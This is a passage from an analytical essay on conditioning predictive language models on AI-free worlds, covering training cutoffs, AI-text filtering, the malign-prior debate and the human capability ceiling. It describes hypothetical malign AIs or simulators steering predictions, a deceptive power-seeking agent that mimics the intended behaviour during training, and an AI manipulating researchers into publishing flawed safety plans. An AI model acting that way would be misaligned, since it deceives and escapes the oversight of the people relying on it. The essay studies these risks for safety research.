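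The earlier cutoff also leaves a longer period before capable AI for users to ask about. They could ask a model trained on text up to 1930 for work dated 1940 or 1960, decades before any AI could write capably. With a cutoff at the end of 2021, that period is less than a year, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and chatbot text then began to fill the internet. That model's training text also includes news of GPT-3, which could already write passable articles, and years of argument about deceptive AI.

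But the running example is AI alignment, and a model whose training text uses "computer" to mean a clerk can't do alignment research. Users would have to explain digital computers, neural networks and the problem itself in the prompt. Talkie's one-line programs suggest it could do little with such an explanation. A more capable vintage model might follow it, but the explanation would also be evidence that thinking machines exist or soon will, so the prior that made 1930 attractive would no longer apply. The early cutoff is better suited to questions people of the time could have asked, such as problems in pure mathematics.

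A model trained on text up to 2021 would understand the question. Evans notes that most of the high-quality text available today already existed by then, so the model could also be much larger. Its users would have to condition on chip shortages or similar events to keep AI out of the following years, and those events would have to be fairly plausible.

A cutoff between Talkie's and 2021, such as 2000, may be better than either. By 2000, researchers had published decades of work on computing and neural networks, but machines wrote almost no prose and there was much less public discussion of dangerous AI. A model with that cutoff would need less explanation than Talkie and would probably have a far lower prior for AI authors than a model from 2021. The finance models show that developers can build such a model, though the finance models are small. Copyright is a practical obstacle, because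 most books published between 1931 and 2000 are not free to use.

The exact cutoff year matters less than it appears to, because records of a period keep appearing long after it ends. Liu's model was supposed to be trained only on text up to 1840, but its surprise, measured against a modern model's, was lowest for events of the 1770s and rose almost steadily after that. The court chronicles that supplied most of its later material stop at 1820, and officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. A model trained on text up to 2021 would likewise have learned less about the AI of 2021 than about the AI of 2018. Its effective cutoff would be earlier than intended, which is the safer error when the aim is to exclude AI authors.

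## Could modern text be used with AI writing removed?

Stopping the training text at 2021 excludes everything people have written since, including nearly all research on today's AI systems. Developers could instead keep collecting new text and remove whatever AIs wrote. The training data would then include many human accounts of AIs but none of their output. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way might learn that AIs exist but that its camera, the process that turns events into training text, doesn't capture their writing. If so, the model would predict a human author even for text that an AI would be far more likely to write. Users could then ask about 2026 without inventing an event, such as a chip shortage, to explain the absence of AI writing.

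### By AIs, about AIs, or about dangerous AIs

Suppose a newspaper prints a reporter's story about an AI that proved a theorem, a columnist's warning that AIs may turn on us, and a recipe that a chatbot wrote. A filter for text by AIs removes only the recipe. A filter for text about AIs removes the story and the column. A filter for text about dangerous AIs removes only the column.

The hope about the camera depends on removing text by AIs and keeping text about them, since a model can learn that AI writing is missing only if it also learns that AIs write. Removing text about AIs is instead meant to keep the model ignorant of them, like a vintage model. But if the chatbot's recipe and millions of similar pages stay in the training data, the model still learns to imitate their author, even if it has no name for that author.

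One option in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* is to remove text about dangerous AIs, which lowers the model's prior for a hidden AI but also makes the model somewhat less capable. The loss is particularly large for the running example, because a model that has never read about deceptive AI is poorly equipped to predict research on preventing it.

### How much AI text is there to remove?

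*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of 5.1 million pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers widely use for training. The researchers ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking crawls from before 2022, when almost any page flagged as AI-written had to be a false alarm.

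In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained writing that an AI had produced or edited. That share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for pages only in English, 17% for pages with no English, and about 6% for both university and government sites.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. It used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for AI text the detector missed. That explains only part of the gap, because a detector that catches 72% of AI text would flag 10% of pages if the true share were 14%. The two teams also used different detection thresholds and different methods of extracting text from the pages.

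Both overall figures mix old pages with new ones, but the only reason to filter instead of stopping at 2021 is to include recent human writing. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which published the study, reports in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the dated pages may not be typical of new ones.

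Developers also add AI text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of having models rephrase web pages as training documents, and one of its set-ups produced more than 10 million such documents. A developer who removed all AI writing would lose this material too.

### What happens when the filter misses some?

Hubinger and colleagues' first objection is that the rule "never predict AI text" doesn't fit the training data if even one AI document gets through the filter. A model that gave AI text zero probability would have an infinite loss on that document, so it has to learn that AI text is rare rather than absent.

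AI writing would not be very rare in modern text filtered with current detectors. Open Pangram, the detector that both web studies used, caught 72% of the AI-written English in a standard test and 36% of the AI text in a test of other languages. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. If developers applied it to the English-only pages from August 2026, roughly one in eight of the pages they kept would still contain AI writing.

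Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Going by Visokay and colleagues' figures, it catches about 87% of the AI text in the English test, which would leave AI writing on about 6% of the pages kept. Both percentages are rough estimates because the test consists largely of text from models of around 2023. The leading models in Desai and colleagues' experiments would probably do better, but an average crawl contains about 1.6 billion usable pages, and running a frontier model on all of them would be expensive.

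A filter that misses some AI writing is still better than none. Suppose an AI-written document is 20 times as likely as a human-written one to fit a prompt. If AIs wrote 33% of the training documents, Bayes' rule gives a 91% chance of an AI author. Cutting their share to 6% lowers the chance to 56%, and cutting it to 0.1% lowers it to 2%. People who want to ask for exceptional work therefore need a filter far better than today's detectors, though not a perfect one.

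This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the missed documents as a random sample of AI writing, when they are the ones that looked most human to the detector. A predictor trained on them could learn that AI text reaches its training data when it is good enough to pass the detector, and a malign superintelligence's text would presumably pass easily.

One option is to remove any text that might be AI-written. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The results were very sensitive to labelling errors, but even a poor classifier could work well if the researchers set it to remove more text and used enough computation for training. Developers could also use only selected sources. On university sites, where the AI share is already about 6%, a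 detector as good as Pangram 4 might bring it below 1%, but using only such sites would exclude most of the web.

Training methods might also tolerate some AI text that a filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs what a model learns about an unwanted topic into a separate set of parameters. Once labelled examples have established this pattern, unlabelled ones mostly update the same parameters. The method worked almost as well with up to 20% of the text on the unwanted topic unlabelled. It is unclear whether this would work for authorship, because AI writing covers every topic that human writing does.

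Some documents mix human and AI writing. A reporter's article may quote a chatbot, and a filter that works on whole documents must either drop the article or keep the quotation. Rathi and Radford's method works on individual tokens, so it could keep the article and exclude the quotation from the training loss. But then training wouldn't penalise the model for predicting AI text where the quotation begins, so the model wouldn't learn that such text never appears.

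### Would the model learn the intended rule?

Even a perfect filter wouldn't determine how the model generalises from the filtered data. Hubinger and colleagues say we don't understand how models generalise the details of how their training data was collected. Suppose developers remove every page that scores above 0.5 on a detector. The model could learn either that AIs never write its training text or that its training text never sounds like a chatbot. Both rules fit the data, but under the second, the model could still predict text written by an AI that sounds like a 1990s physicist.

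As with a rewritten past, the model may also learn to predict the filter. That is the aim when the filter removes text written by AIs, provided the model learns the right version of the filter. But it defeats the purpose of removing text about AIs, because a capable predictor might infer that AIs exist and that somebody has hidden them. For example, news from 2026 with every mention of AI removed would still describe enormous new data centres without saying what they were for.

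Rathi and Radford's results suggest that models represent what was filtered out of their training data. A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activations could separate medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as one using an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They suspect that the models distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they haven't. That is encouraging for the camera idea, which requires a model to represent where its training data ends.

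The models' answers to medical questions are less encouraging. After chat training, they still used medical words, but almost always wrongly, as when one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Filtering had made the models bad at medicine, but it hadn't made them treat medical text as something that never occurs. By analogy, if a prompt implied an AI author, a predictor that had never read AI writing might produce a poor imitation of an AI, whereas the proposal needs it to predict a human author instead.

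The last objection is that a malign AI could get people to write what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues think this objection may be fatal. For example, an AI could persuade a respected researcher that a flawed safety plan is sound, and the researcher could then publish it in their own words. A filter for AI writing would keep the text because a person wrote it, and a predictor that had learned to exclude AI authors could still predict it.

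Developers could try to remove human prose that carries an AI's ideas. Desai and colleagues' best models often identified the source of a text's ideas as well as its prose, but the ideas of a malign AI trying to stay hidden would be much harder to identify. The AI would also have to find a person willing to write the text, which rules out some things it might want to say. That isn't much protection if the person will copy out a long technical document without understanding it. Filtering also wouldn't lower the probability that a malign AI controls the predicted world, so users would still need plausible conditions or early dates.

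### Experiments that filtered the training text

No published experiment seems to have removed AI-written text and then checked which authors a predictor expects. The nearest ones removed topics.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter, a list of keywords, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. On questions about the removed material, the filtered models scored around chance when they couldn't compare possible answers. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general abilities.

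The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of that kind of text. This was more than ten times as much training as models made safer only after pre-training could resist. *DETER* (2026) used a different measure and found much less resistance. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, a filtered model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered one.

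O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use the dangerous facts when the prompt supplied them. A model trained without text about AIs would probably also learn about them from a prompt that described them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Predicting that a text has a human author seems more like a general tendency, because it depends on patterns across all the training data.

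*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) addressed the subject more directly by varying the text about AI used to train models of the same size. A keyword filter removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, 9.3% of the main training data. Two other models were trained with all this text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model was then told it was an AI assistant and given 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any post-training. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

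| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Some of the effect remained after post-training on sample conversations and preferences. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which Tice and colleagues can't fully explain. They trained each model only once and didn't test the long reinforcement learning used for newer models.

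These results show how an assistant behaves, not whether a predictor excludes AI authors. Every question identified the model as an AI, so even the filtered model was predicting what an AI would do. It predicted a better-behaved AI, which might help if the predicted world contained an AI anyway. But the filter removed text about AIs, not text by them, so the model couldn't have learned from it that AI writing never reaches its training data.

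The most effective treatment would work against that lesson. Tice and colleagues had models such as GPT-5 Mini write the extra documents, almost 15 million across the good and bad versions. Developers have a reason to add AI writing to the training data if they want a well-behaved assistant, but to remove it if they want a predictor of humans, so the same base model may not serve both purposes.

Researchers could test this directly without a very large model. They could start with text from before 2022, add human writing about AIs, and train several copies of a model with AI-written documents making up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. They could then give each copy the opening of an AI-written document and measure how strongly its continuation resembled AI prose. Prompting the copies for increasingly impressive work would show whether those trained without AI writing kept predicting human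 authors, and how much AI writing a filter could miss before that changed.

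## Can AIs outside the predicted world or after its time still shape the prediction?

Early dates, plausible conditions and filtered training text all make it less likely that an AI inside the predicted world wrote the text, but they protect less against AIs that exist somewhere else. A predictor might assign some probability to a future AI simulating the source of its data. It might treat its own existence as a fact that every predicted history must lead to. Or it might give answers that suit similar predictors elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues take all three possibilities seriously, but no one seems to have published an experiment that tests for them in a language model.

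### Data that might come from a simulation

A powerful AI centuries from now could run thousands of detailed simulations of the early twenty-first century. Each simulation would contain the web pages that developers used to train the predictor, and its history would match the real one until somebody asks the predictor for a plan for safe AI. The AI would then alter the simulation so that a flawed plan appears. The training data doesn't show whether the pages came from the real internet or a simulated one. If most copies of those pages are simulated according to the predictor's model of the world, its best prediction is the flawed plan.

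Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, in which an observer draws conclusions about the world from its own existence and position in it. The future AI influences the answer only because the predictor calculates that such an AI is likely to exist and what it would do, so the AI doesn't have to send anything back in time.

A predictor could start with a high prior for being in a simulation, in which case no prompt would help. An improbable condition could also raise the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, just as it could raise the probability it assigns to a hidden AI inside the predicted world. For example, if the condition is that a random draw produced the rare number that means people will ignore the predictor's answer, that number could be evidence of a simulation, because whoever runs one can set it.

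The prior probability of a simulation therefore also limits how improbable a condition can safely be. Asking about the past doesn't remove this limit, because a future AI can simulate 1930 as well as 2026. In the earlier example, a model trained on data up to 1930 assigned a 99% probability to there being no hidden AI, given a condition with a one in 10,000 chance. Suppose the model also assigns a prior probability of one in 1,000 to a simulation whose operator would be certain to stage that condition. The probability that the prediction is free of both influences is then only about 9%.

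The condition is evidence for a simulator only if that simulator is interested in the predictor. One studying the weather would produce the condition no more often than the real world does. Training only on old text might help more than Hubinger and colleagues allow. If models learn about simulated worlds from modern philosophy and science fiction, a model trained only on text up to 1930 would presumably give those worlds less weight. But a model that searches through every possible explanation of its data could find the right one even if nobody had described it.

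### Fixed and open ideas of the camera

Whether a predictor considers simulations at all depends on how it represents its camera. If that representation is fixed, the camera is a particular physical process, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. The predictor may be uncertain about details, such as which pages the scraper missed, but it considers only processes that exist in the physical world. It can ignore simulated websites even if it assigns a high probability to simulations being common, just as someone forecasting the temperature at Heathrow can ignore the weather at the Heathrow in a flight simulator.

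One open possibility is that the model treats the source of its data as another unknown. It considers hypotheses such as a real internet and a simulated one, and averages their predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

Hubinger and colleagues want the model to learn the fixed idea but suspect that the open one is simpler to learn. The open idea requires only a general method for working out where the model's data comes from, while the fixed idea also requires a rule about which sources count, and that rule has to exclude simulated ones. They suggest making data collection as simple as possible, so that the model needs less capacity to represent the intended camera. This conflicts with filtering out AI-written text, since every filter makes the camera more complicated.

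### The malign prior argument

Solomonoff induction is the extreme form of the open idea. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as a theoretical ideal for predicting sequences that a computable process generated. The method considers every program that could have printed the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. It then predicts what comes next by averaging the programs' predictions according to these weights, which are known as the Solomonoff prior or universal prior. No computer can calculate the weights exactly, and they depend on the programming language used to measure length. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), a philosophical treatment, argues that the usual answers to these two problems are in tension with each other.

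Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior is malign, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Xu guesses that it might take about 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading out a result. He treats 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

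The inhabitants of such a universe might realise that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They could simulate that person's world and make part of their own universe reproduce the person's data exactly. A program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would then predict the data as well as a program that nobody is manipulating. The inhabitants could then change the output to suit themselves when the time comes for the decision.

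An honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one camera from everything in it, which could take a lot of bits. The simulators' program can specify some of this in fewer bits, because the simulators concentrate on places where somebody is making an important decision. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and about one decision in 1,000. Concentrating their predictions on those cases would save about 30 to 40 bits.

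Wyeth had assumed that Solomonoff induction would sensibly handle hypotheses in which simulators produce its data, but came to think that it fails to account for the fact that it is running on a computer (*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, 2025). Under its prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star, so data from a computer on an inhabited planet is improbable. Simulators who care about decision makers would explain why it gets such data anyway. Wyeth compares this to arguing that, since you are a thinking being and not a rock, a thinking being who takes a personal interest in you probably made the universe.

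### Do simulators have the means and a motive?

The simulators can't see which part of their universe the program reads out. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen imagined a simple machine with 80 output instructions, each with three possibilities. Even simulators who understood everything else about the machine would face 3^80 (about 10^38) equally likely output rules. Cohen argued that no amount of intelligence would let them do better than guessing.

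Christiano replied that the simulators could ignore the rules they could not affect and act on many of the others at once. For example, they could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe. They only have to find channels that are likelier than a program that reads out one ordinary camera on Earth, which is itself very peculiar. The attempt would not have to take many resources, either. If they made it with a probability of 1%, their hypothesis would lose only about 7 bits.

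nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the simulators can't calculate the prior they want to influence. They would have to study people who use a computable substitute, and practical substitutes favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before it produces any data is extremely slow, so it would have little weight. If the substitute did include the simulators' own universe, they would be simulating themselves, always more slowly than real time. By the time they saw which of their actions mattered, those actions would be in the past.

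A commenter answered that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose between its advisers without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist replied that an idealised model can be wrong about the main result as well as the details. For instance, a model of air that leaves out the thin layer next to a wing will get the forces on the wing badly wrong.

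Wyeth also lists what the simulators would need. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late moment takes more bits. They need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, including one by Charlie Steiner, who says in its title that the prior is malign but it's not a big deal.

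A future AI in our own universe would avoid some of these difficulties, because it would know our physics and might have records of our websites and predictors. Its motive is harder to explain, because the people it would be trying to influence made their decisions long ago. Running the simulations would be like carrying out a threat after the victim has decided whether to give in. It would make sense only if the AI reasoned that the predictor had already predicted whether it would run them.

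A predictor that ignored such threats would give nobody a reason to make them. Hubinger and colleagues consider this but think it would require training something more like an agent, which their proposal is meant to avoid. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem, but another replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can decide anything, and that malign hypotheses would already have affected those beliefs.

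### Would a trained network take simulators seriously?

Large language models aren't Solomonoff inductors. According to *Learning Universal Predictors*, searching through all possible programs takes immense computing power, so researchers have developed approximations. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can't simulate even one universe. Its prior comes mostly from its training text, as Jermyn noted in the discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models*.

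Those differences rule out a literal version of the argument, but a model could reason about simulators without simulating them. A reviewer of Xu's post argues that the argument requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to estimate what simulators would want. The reviewer thinks it could apply to neural networks. Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, and a predictor trained on human writing might well have similarly limited confidence.

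Training doesn't reward a network for considering that its data might come from a simulation. If the simulation copies the real data perfectly, this hypothesis predicts the same text as the hypothesis that the data are real, so considering it can't lower the loss. It also takes up capacity that the network could use for something else. Hubinger and colleagues see some hope in this, but point out that a network might learn a general method of searching for explanations because the method is useful elsewhere. The network would then get the simulation hypothesis from that method without needing extra capacity for it.

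Training also counts against only some versions of the hypothesis. Suppose one version gives each document a one-in-a-million chance of containing an intervention by the simulators. Ten billion ordinary documents would lower its odds relative to the plain hypothesis by a factor of e^10,000, which effectively rules it out. The same documents would not lower the odds of a version in which the simulators wait for one important question after training.

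A commenter on Wyeth's post described a formal guarantee with the same gap. If a version of Solomonoff induction considers only programs of limited length and running time, its total prediction error can exceed that of any program in the set by at most roughly that program's length in bits. This limits how often a malign hypothesis can be wrong, but another commenter pointed out that it could save its errors for when they mattered, or make them about counterfactuals that nobody will check. Predictions of AI-free worlds are counterfactuals of this kind.

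My reading of the balance is that capture by simulators in other universes is unlikely in anything resembling today's models.

 
The more plausible route is through human writing about simulations, which a very capable model could combine with an improbable prompt.

### A model that knows it exists

Suppose developers train a model on text up to 2018, then give it a report that governments banned AI chips in 2019. The model may still have one piece of information about the years after 2018, which is that somebody built it. Hubinger and colleagues add that its size, its architecture and the amount of text it was trained on could provide more. Training on trillions of words, for example, takes a lot of chips.

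If the model treats its existence as a fact about the predicted world, it will give more probability to histories in which the ban fails. Suppose that, going by the report alone, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting and a 10% chance of collapsing within a few years. Somebody builds a model like this one in 1% of the histories where the ban lasts and 80% of those where it collapses. Conditioning on the model's existence then raises the chance of collapse from 10% to about 90%, and the predicted history leads to the kind of AI the ban was supposed to exclude.

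Asking only about the years before the model's construction doesn't fully solve this, because the construction date can vary between histories. In a world with more chips, developers might have finished the model two years earlier. The model's estimate of how long its construction took may also be uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues think this failure might be acceptable if the resulting answers were self-fulfilling in the predicted world but not in ours. It would still be dangerous if the model found answers that were self-fulfilling in many worlds.

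A model could avoid the mistake by recognising that it exists in the real world and that the predicted world may not contain it, just as a novelist can write about a world where her parents never met. This separation is harder for a predictor with a fixed idea of its camera. Such a predictor assumes the camera exists and predicts what it would record, but the camera includes people who collect text to train language models, so it would not exist in a world without language models.

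An early date helps with later AIs, but not with simulators. If a physicist wrote the page in 1940, the model's existence requires only that somebody eventually scans the page and trains a model on it, which could happen a century later without affecting what the physicist wrote.

The argument also assumes that pre-training teaches a model that it exists. Hubinger and colleagues say this knowledge is only slightly useful for predicting text. In the comments, Jacob Pfau objected that this seemed to clash with their concern about anthropic reasoning. He expected the knowledge to become more useful as developers cleaned their data more thoroughly. Hubinger agreed that it matters in pre-training but thought it mattered less than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world. In pre-training, it could help a model predict how developers selected its data, for instance, or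 what other AIs will write.

### Predictors that answer alike

Two copies of a chess program will play the same move in the same position without exchanging any signal. Language models with similar training might also give similar answers, and a model that has learned this could account for it in its own answers.

Suppose 100 investment funds each use a similar model to forecast the price of a share. If one fund sells, the price falls by 0.2%, and if all of them sell, it falls by 20%. A model that takes the other forecasts as given has no reason to predict a crash, because its own forecast can barely move the price. A model that expects the others to make the same forecast as it does can predict a 20% fall and be right, because all the funds would then sell. This works almost as well if nobody reads that model's own forecast, since the other 99 funds still sell. In the earlier example, a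 bank used one model to predict another, but here the forecasts match because the models are similar, without any model having to predict another.

Whether a model reasons this way depends on what it counts as a consequence of its answer. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so a model that followed it would ignore the other funds' forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a "lonely" version, under which a model would ignore the direct effects of its predictions on other agents. They think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictor learns, and they aren't sure that decision theory is the right way to describe predictors.

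The same reasoning could apply across the steps of one long task. Suppose users have a model write a research programme in ten instalments, feeding each one back in before asking for the next. A model that optimises only its current prediction gains nothing by making later instalments easier to predict. But if it is uncertain which instalment it is writing, or cooperates with its later runs, it might write a dull first instalment that makes the other nine easier to predict.

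Conditioning on an AI-free world protects much better against correlated predictors than against simulators. If the predicted world contains no predictors, no answers similar to the model's can affect what happens there. Removing only the model wouldn't be enough, because similar models from other companies would remain. This is another reason Hubinger and colleagues want to exclude all powerful AIs.

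### What interpretability would have to show

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that prompts or ordinary training can rule out anthropic capture. They think researchers would need interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, to be confident of ruling it out. Finding a representation of simulated worlds wouldn't show that anything was wrong, since a model needs one to predict science fiction and philosophy. Researchers would have to show that this representation doesn't affect the model's estimate of where its own data comes from.

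Researchers could adapt the method that Heidari and colleagues used to find a direction separating tests from real use. They would look for a direction that separates real from simulated sources, then strengthen or remove it while the model continues an ordinary news report. If the model treats the camera as fixed, the report should change little. They would need to repeat this with the improbable conditions that users plan to use, because the possibility of a simulator might affect the model's predictions only when the prompt gives evidence for one.

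The effect of a model's knowledge of its own existence would be easier to test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on text up to 2018, with documents describing its size and construction added for one copy, and ask both to continue reports of a chip ban. If the copy trained on those documents predicted the ban's collapse more often, it would be using its own existence as evidence about the predicted world.

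A deceptive agent would be harder to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an agent seeking power could behave as if it had the intended camera, because it would work out during training which predictions served its aims. Such an agent might be simpler than an honest predictor with a fixed camera, since it wouldn't have to store a rule about which sources count. Researchers would therefore have to identify both what the model represents about its data and how it chooses its output. They couldn't rely on checking its answers, because nobody can observe what people in a counterfactual world would have written.

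## How capable can the answers be if only humans are predicted?

Excluding AI authors also limits a predictor's answers to what some person or group of people could plausibly have written. This limit on quality is the human ceiling, and it depends on which people the prompt implies.

Hubinger and colleagues use "max human" to mean the level of whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They don't say how large the group is, so the level is only a rough guide. Suppose a hospital wants software that catches dangerous prescriptions. A typical person couldn't write any, while the best programmer alive might write a useful version in a few months. At the max human level, several hundred of the best programmers, doctors and statisticians could do far better if they had five years and all the money and data they asked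 for.

Without careful conditioning, a predictor might become unsafe as soon as users ask for more capable answers than a median person would produce. Hubinger and colleagues hope that conditioning on worlds without AI can keep answers safe up to the level of the most capable humans.

The predictor's own ability also limits its answers. A model that is bad at statistics can't imitate a team of great statisticians, even if the prompt calls for one. The people it predicts also can't run real experiments. If they report a drug trial, the model has made up the results, which are only as reliable as its knowledge of medicine.

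### Why a better description of the world doesn't help

Suppose a user asks for text so good that even the best human group would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing it. The prompt describes an AI-free world convincingly enough that the model assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to a hidden AI. If a hidden AI would write text this good one time in a hundred, the text is still 10,000 times as likely to come from a hidden AI as from humans. To make human authorship more likely, the user would have to get the probability of a hidden AI below one in ten billion. Every detail added to the prompt also makes the condition it describes less probable.

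Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking for something beyond any conceivable human society essentially guarantees that the model will predict an AI.

A request below the ceiling should still be conditioned on an AI-free world. Suppose the best human group would have a 1% chance of finding a certain proof and an AI would certainly find it. In the world just described, the proof's author is about 10,000 times as likely to be a human as an AI, but in a world where half of all mathematicians are AIs, the author is 100 times as likely to be an AI.

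### Asking only for what the model can do

Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for abilities that the model doesn't have. A more demanding request makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, and it doesn't improve the answer if the model is already writing as well as it can. They suggest listing increasingly unlikely conditions, measuring the model's performance down the list, and stopping when it no longer improves.

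For example, a user might hide 100 bugs in a program and ask for reviews by increasingly impressive authors. The figures below are invented and assume a 0.1% prior probability that a hidden AI exists, which would be certain to stage each condition.

| Author the prompt implies | Probability of the condition without a hidden AI | Bugs found | Chance of a hidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent programmer | 50% | 40 | 0.2% |
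| A well-known security expert | 10% | 55 | 1% |
| The best reviewer in the world | 1% | 62 | 9% |
| A team that has never missed a bug | 0.1% | 62 | 50% |

Asking for the perfect team adds much more risk and finds no more bugs, so the user should never do it. The rule doesn't determine whether finding seven extra bugs is worth raising the risk from 1% to 9%, and a cautious user would stop at the security expert.

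To learn that performance has stopped improving, the user has to try at least one condition that is too demanding. This may be acceptable when the output is a list of bugs that people can check. It is harder to accept for safety research, where readers might give a malign AI's plan a high score because the AI wrote it to persuade them. A sudden jump in quality could then be a sign that the predicted author is now an AI instead of a human. Users could find the stopping point on checkable tasks first, but a model's limit at finding bugs may not match its limit at research.

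Hubinger and colleagues describe three stages as models improve. At first, any prompt is safe because the model has no dangerous abilities to bring out. Later, careful conditioning is necessary and may work. Eventually the model's abilities exceed the highest human level, and the researchers know of no safe way to draw out the abilities beyond that level.

### Can a model beat the people it learned from?

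Predicting only humans might limit a model's answers less than it seems, if the model could still write better than any of its human sources. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) derives five ways an imitator could outperform people. One is by averaging out the errors in different people's answers to the same question.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to determine its rating.

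The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely options. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its predicted probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500.

Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten bad moves at random, so each bad move has a probability of 6%. A model that imitates the players faithfully also plays the best move 40% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely move plays the best one every time, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that perfect imitation at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best source when every source is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. This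 is because it produces an average of the sources, which can't be better than the best of them.

Voting works only if people make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its sources, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those players' moves were too similar. A player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

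Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outperform the sources it was trained on. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This improvement again came from voting, and it required a low sampling temperature.

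A model can also learn which writers are reliable. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Lawyers write about law more often than chemists do, so most text about law comes from people who understand it.

The hardest test required the model to combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. For example, one expert might know where somebody was born and another which language people speak there. The model had learned almost all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

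In all these experiments, the sources could have matched the model by voting, asking the right expert or talking to each other. The results therefore show models beating individuals, but give no evidence that a model can exceed max human, which includes what a large, well-organised group could do. They do suggest that a predictor could get closer to a group's performance even if the prompt doesn't describe a group.

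A low temperature may also make a model stop predicting humans. The chess models had learned only from modest players, but a predictor trained on modern games has also learned from chess engines, and a long run of faultless moves might lead it to predict that an engine is playing. Similarly, if users keep choosing the most likely continuation of a research paper, the text may contain so few human mistakes that the model starts predicting an AI.

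### Speed and copies

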